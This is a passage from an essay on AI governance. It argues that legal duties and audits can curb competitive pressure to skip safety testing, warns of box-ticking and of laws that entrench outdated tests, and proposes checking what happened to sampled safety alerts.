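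A legal duty shared by all large developers also reduces the competitive pressure to skip testing. A developer that chooses to test for two extra weeks may lose customers to its rivals. If they all have to do the extra testing, none gains by skipping it, provided that the regulator can detect those who do. A recurring duty can also outlast the people who first cared about it. A company can dissolve an internal safety team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, but it would still have to complete an annual audit required by law.

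Some benefits of a law may come before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues report that companies that expect regulation write internal policies, create specialist jobs and fund responsible AI work. Such expectations might help explain why frontier safety frameworks spread in 2025. But a framework is also one of the easiest things a company can produce to satisfy a future regulator.

One objection to outside requirements is that they encourage box-ticking, which practitioners already complain of in their own companies' checks. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Where the law was vague, employers set up formal personnel procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of proper care even if the underlying practices had not changed. Ari Waldman later observed a similar pattern in privacy, which weakens the most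 encouraging comparison for AI. After an accident, an AI developer could likewise point to its published framework even if its engineers had never used it.

More precise laws would leave less room for this, but they could make the wrong practice mandatory. If a law had required the cybersecurity tests that OpenAI has since retired, engineers might still be running them and have less time to build harder ones. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. The EU has tried to reduce the problem by allowing officials to update parts of the AI Act without a new law.

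Audits can also become a formality, as QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case did. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to a company and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would make auditors more independent, but an auditor could still spend a week reading policies and learn little about the work.

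Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for fewer exhaustive reports and make companies show how they acted on the risks they identified. An auditor could check this by choosing 20 serious alerts at random from the past year and asking what happened after each one. If the company can show that 15 were false, three led to repairs and two stopped a test, its alert system affects the work. But if nobody can say what happened to 12 of them, the system has little effect in practice, however good the company's published framework is.
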